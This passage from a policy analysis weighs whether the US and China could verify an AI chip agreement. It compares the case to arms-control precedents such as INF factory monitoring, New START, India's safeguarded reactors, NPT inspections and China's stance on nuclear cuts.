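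### Why Beijing might reject the count

Chinese officials would notice that every outside source of information about American chips depends on the United States for its defense. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. In 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because American rules required it to. If the US government told TSMC to leave 68,900 chips out of a report, a Chinese analyst would have little reason to expect TSMC to refuse.

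Such a fraud would still be difficult. TSMC would have to alter its packaging records, and the memory makers would have to leave about 550,000 stacks of HBM out of theirs. Two foreign governments and the staff of several competing companies might have to know. Chinese intelligence has long recruited people in Taiwan's military and chip industry, so Washington could not be confident that the fraud would stay secret. Beijing would probably find the companies' records more convincing than anything the Commerce Department gave it, but would want to check them against its own sources.

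TSMC has also been wrong about who was buying its chips without any instruction from Washington. After TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies through another company. TSMC presumably counted the dies correctly but recorded the wrong buyer. An American agency could use a front company in the same way, and only checks at the data center would reveal it.

Inspectors from countries that both sides trust could reduce the problem by counting chips at the packaging plants. Beijing might prefer Chinese inspectors, but Taiwan would almost certainly refuse them, and international inspection of nuclear materials in Taiwan has worked. Beijing would want the inspectors' report to list the plants under "Taiwan, China," as the IAEA lists reactors. Taipei has accepted that label for nuclear inspection mainly because it had no better alternative, but it could ask for better terms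 for chip inspection because the world's AI chips pass through its factories.

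## Whether states have accepted unequal inspection before

Governments have signed several agreements that gave one side more inspectors, heavier duties or more room to keep secrets than the other. Any count of chips, in Taiwan or in China, would also expose one side more than the other. The earlier agreements weaken the pessimistic case about factories, which assumes that no state will limit itself unless it can check its rival equally well. But most of the governments got something in return for unequal terms, and few of the agreements resemble the one that Washington and Beijing would have to make.

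### Inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The ban was hardest to verify in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk, where a missile plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and the Soviet Union intended to keep assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar railcars, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history.

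The negotiators agreed that each country could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant in the other, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk the Americans weighed, measured and imaged railcars, and eight times a year they could choose a missile canister and have it opened. If the plant shipped 50 missiles a year and five were banned, eight random openings would have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, even without the imaging.

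The United States had no plant like Votkinsk, so "for reasons of reciprocity" it offered one in Magna, Utah. That plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile the treaty banned. The Federation of American Scientists records that production had stopped in June 1987, a year before Soviet inspectors arrived. The inspectors could stop and measure trucks, but they had little to discover. Both teams' right to stay also depended on Soviet production, and would end if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that looked like banned ones.

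The two countries therefore had formally equal rights, but the Americans learned far more. Moscow accepted this as part of a treaty that removed Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they were roughly ten minutes' flight from Soviet territory. Reciprocity still mattered in practice, and Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

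The arrangement ran its full 13 years and ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after raising concerns about Russian violations since at least 2013, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. By then American officials had given Russia the banned missile's Russian designation, the names of companies that made it and the coordinates of its tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). American intelligence had detected the violation, but the United States could not make Russia stop. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed the missile even if they had stayed, because a different company, based in Yekaterinburg, developed it.

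A chip agreement might include an arrangement like the one at Magna. Washington could open TSMC's Arizona plant to inspectors in exchange for access to SMIC. The duties would look equal, but Chinese inspectors in Phoenix would learn little about the American stock of AI chips, most of which were made in Taiwan. Beijing might accept that to appear equal if the rest of the agreement gave it enough. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1987, though, it could ask for access to something more useful, in this case American data centers.

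### Why New START dropped factory monitoring

The START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear forces, kept the American inspectors at Votkinsk, now to count mobile missiles. It limited each side to 1,100 warheads on these missiles, which travel by road or rail and are hard to count from above. Satellites could not cover the factories all the time, and their images did not always show which vehicles carried missiles, but inspectors at the gates could count every missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. The two sides also recorded each mobile missile's serial number, reported its moves between bases and followed set procedures for destroying it, which is probably the closest any treaty has come to chip accounting.

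The United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before inspectors started counting, and it worried that some were hidden. This worry had eased by 2010, because any hidden missiles would have been old and poorly maintained by then. Hidden chips would age too, though better algorithms could offset that for a time.

The United States again had no real counterpart, since it never deployed a mobile long-range missile. To win Soviet consent, it classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and designated a "final assembly area" at the plant that made the missile's first stage. The Russian inspectors left when the plant stopped making Peacekeeper motors, while the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, just before START expired. For several years, then, Russia hosted American inspectors at a working missile plant without having its own inspectors at an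 American plant.

Russia refused to renew those terms. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 recommendation of the successor treaty, New START, notes that Russia had objected for years to continued monitoring because it had no similar American plant to watch. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted on keeping it. The committee gives other reasons for ending the monitoring. New START had no separate limit on mobile missiles, so an exact count mattered less, and Russia would have to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory.

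The lack of an American counterpart helps explain why Russia wanted the inspectors out, but it explains less well why the United States let them go. Washington already had 15 years of START data, and Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. American officials also believed that Russia planned to cut its forces anyway. If Russia did cheat, the United States could respond by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. If Russian production had been growing quickly, Washington might have offered more to keep the inspectors, though nobody can know whether Russia would have agreed.

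Chinese chip production is growing quickly, so the United States would have much more reason to insist on access. Under a cap on training runs, American chips used for other work could serve as a reserve like the stored warheads, but only if the United States detected cheating in time.

Russia also objected to sharing telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. It was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so equal rules would have revealed more about Russian weapons. The two sides compromised by agreeing to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. In the original START talks, they had traded exemptions for sensitive weapons. The American military didn't want inspectors checking its sea-launched cruise missiles, so a political arrangement outside the treaty covered them instead, and a similar one covered the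 Soviet Union's Backfire bomber.

Instead of keeping the gate inspectors, New START covered each new missile from the time it first left its production facility, according to the treaty text in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Advance notice gave the United States time to point satellites at the plant. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critical analysis, ranks the loss of mobile-missile monitoring among the most significant changes from the old treaty. Notice and satellites were still a reasonable substitute when a handful of large missiles came out each year, but they would be useless for chips, which are small enough to leave in any truck.

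New START did not last either, though unequal factory access had little to do with its end. Russia backed out of on-site inspections in 2023, during its war in Ukraine (Salem, *Senate panel witnesses oppose New START extension*, 2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

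### India's civilian and military reactors

The nearest precedent for checking China's imported chips without inspecting its factories comes from nuclear trade. Under item-specific safeguards, IAEA inspectors monitor particular reactors, equipment and fuel, usually because the seller made monitoring a condition of the sale. They also track any nuclear material those items produce. A plant the buying country built itself is not covered unless its government volunteers it.

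India had accepted such inspections for some imported reactors since the 1970s, but it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Indian analyst Ramachandran explained that India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so the main exporting countries would sell it reactors or fuel only if it put every nuclear facility under inspection. India refused because inspections of every facility would have exposed its weapons program.

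In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India a way around the problem, promising to persuade Congress to change American law and the other exporters to make an exception. In return, India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and admit inspectors to them. The Congressional Research Service said part of the bargain was at odds with nearly three decades of American policy. The exporters made the exception in 2008, and India's new inspection agreement took effect on May 11, 2009, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009).

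Under the plan, India would place 14 of its 22 reactors, accounting for about 65 percent of its nuclear energy output, under safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). India chose the reactors itself, weighing each facility's location and importance to national security. Its Ministry of External Affairs (2006) called the choice "solely an Indian determination" and explained that the weapons program had grown out of civilian research, which made the two hard to separate. India kept its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, off the civilian list.

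American nonproliferation experts warned at the time that the types of facility mattered as much as the number. The same would be true of chips. If inspectors could see two-thirds of China's computing power but Beijing chose which third to leave out, a secret training project might use the excluded third.

Substitution is another weakness. When India imports fuel for its power reactors, it can save more of its own uranium for weapons, even if it uses all the imported fuel in those reactors. China could likewise run its ordinary commercial services on inspected Nvidia chips and use uninspected Huawei chips for secret work. Even accurate inspections of the Nvidia chips would then be almost no help in determining whether China was complying with a limit on total compute.

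In this case, the United States and the other exporters were the ones who accepted the inequality, since they would never learn what India's military reactors produced. The United States got a closer relationship with India and somewhat more inspection than before, while India got fuel and reactors and kept its weapons. The arrangement has lasted more than 17 years, and the share of India's nuclear electricity that comes from inspected reactors has risen to more than 76 percent.

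But the agreement set no limit on India's weapons, so no one had to certify that the uninspected reactors were harmless. The United States could also accept those reactors more easily because it did not see India as a military rival. A similar arrangement with China might be worthwhile as a first step, since it would help measure smuggling and give both governments practice with inspectors. It could support a limit on total compute only while domestic chip production stayed small.

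### Certifying absence under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, openly gives its members different duties. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. The treaty does not require these five to open their weapons plants to inspection. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, some confidence that their neighbors are not building bombs, and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

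Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections of all members except the five it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is strong evidence that states will accept unequal inspection, but most of those that did had no nuclear weapons and little prospect of building them. Several also had an American guarantee of protection. China and the United States are both among the five exempt states, and neither would agree to the duties of the other members.

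The NPT is more useful as a model for certifying that something is absent. IAEA inspectors start with a state's report of all its nuclear material. They measure, seal and film the material and check that the totals balance. These checks can confirm that declared material is still in place, but not that the declaration was complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the facilities it had declared.

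The IAEA responded in 1997 with a voluntary additional protocol. States that accept it report on much more, from uranium mines to exports of specialized equipment, and inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces for stray particles of uranium or plutonium. Agency analysts compare the results with trade records, satellite images and information from other governments. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared material, the agency draws its "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

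The standard is demanding. In 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material. According to the European Union, the number was still 75 by June 2026, with 63 states under evaluation. For most of those 63, the agency hasn't gathered and assessed enough information to rule out undeclared material, but it doesn't suspect them of having any.

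Japan is the best evidence that inspectors can certify a country that owns the relevant factories. It enriches uranium and has separated plutonium on its own territory, so foreign suppliers' records could never account for all its material. It accepted the additional protocol in 1999 and has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. But Japan gave inspectors extensive access for years before it was certified, and it had little reason to hide anything from the United States, which protects it.

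A poor initial inventory can undermine later verification. Some states with very little nuclear material have an older type of agreement that exempts them from giving the IAEA an initial report of their material. The IAEA warns that this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible annual conclusion about those states. Inspectors would face the same problem on a much larger scale with the chips China already has.

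Inspectors can also lose knowledge they once had. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that its inspectors had not been able to verify the material since the bombing. According to the European Union, the agency has also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning that it can no longer connect its old records to what exists now. If inspectors left a Chinese chip factory for six months while it kept running, they would have the same gap in their count, and returning would not fill it.

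Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA 2026). Iran has obvious reasons to say so, but other governments will have noticed that inspectors had been visiting some of the sites that were later bombed, whether or not the visits helped anyone choose targets. The Chinese government would find it hard to dismiss Coe and Vaynman's point that inspection can endanger the inspected state.

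The comparison between nuclear and chip inspections may be weakest on physical evidence. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium tends to leave particles that a laboratory can identify years later, even after a cleanup. An AI chip leaves no such trace in a building after someone removes it, so chip inspectors would have to rely more on records, equipment purchases and people willing to talk.

### Why China stays out of nuclear cuts

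China's refusal to join American and Russian arms reductions is the most direct evidence about how it might treat a compute agreement. On October 16, 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, because its nuclear forces were nowhere near the scale of America's or Russia's (孟, 2026, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*). She added that the United States, with its huge arsenal, had a special duty to disarm first.

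*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, calls for the largest nuclear powers to make drastic, verifiable cuts and says that all nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe." It argues that transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's situation, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. China therefore offers its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as its main measure of transparency. It also objects to American missile defenses, which could stop a larger share of a small force than of a large one.

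China's arsenal is growing, which weakens its claim to restraint. It has around 620 warheads and will probably have more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to a Pentagon estimate cited in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026). American intelligence believes China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026). *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) reports that China's white paper gives only a limited explanation for the expansion.

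Secrecy has a military purpose for the weaker side. If an enemy doesn't know how many missiles China has or where they are, it can't be confident of destroying them all in a first strike. That reason applies less to AI chips, which don't have to survive an attack to be useful. It would apply more if the two countries came to rely on threats to sabotage each other's data centers.

The objection about scale applies even more strongly to chips. The United States has about six times as many warheads in its military stockpile as China. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Nvidia alone will produce about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. If Beijing applied its nuclear position to compute, it would ask the United States to make deep cuts, and so give up its lead, before inspectors could enter any Chinese factory.

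China's position may have softened a little. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Xi, Trump and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump said the same morning that China had offered to stop building weapons but wanted the United States to give up 2,000 of its own. If his account is accurate, Beijing has specific terms in mind. But Mao had restated the demand for deep cuts only a month earlier, and the five recognized nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions.

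By the end of 2024, China had accepted 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, and its government says no other member has received as many. The main reason is that China has declared more industrial facilities than any other member. The convention applies the same rules to every member, and the inspectors work for an international organization in The Hague. China still carries the heaviest inspection burden, and the same might happen under a compute agreement that opened every AI chip factory to inspection.

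China gives up less under the Chemical Weapons Convention than it would by accepting chip inspections. It says it has no chemical weapons of its own, and few of the chemical plants open to inspection are as strategically important as SMIC's chip factories. Most industrial inspections under the convention check facilities that a government has already declared. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, declared or not, but none has ever done so. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would need inspections of this kind.
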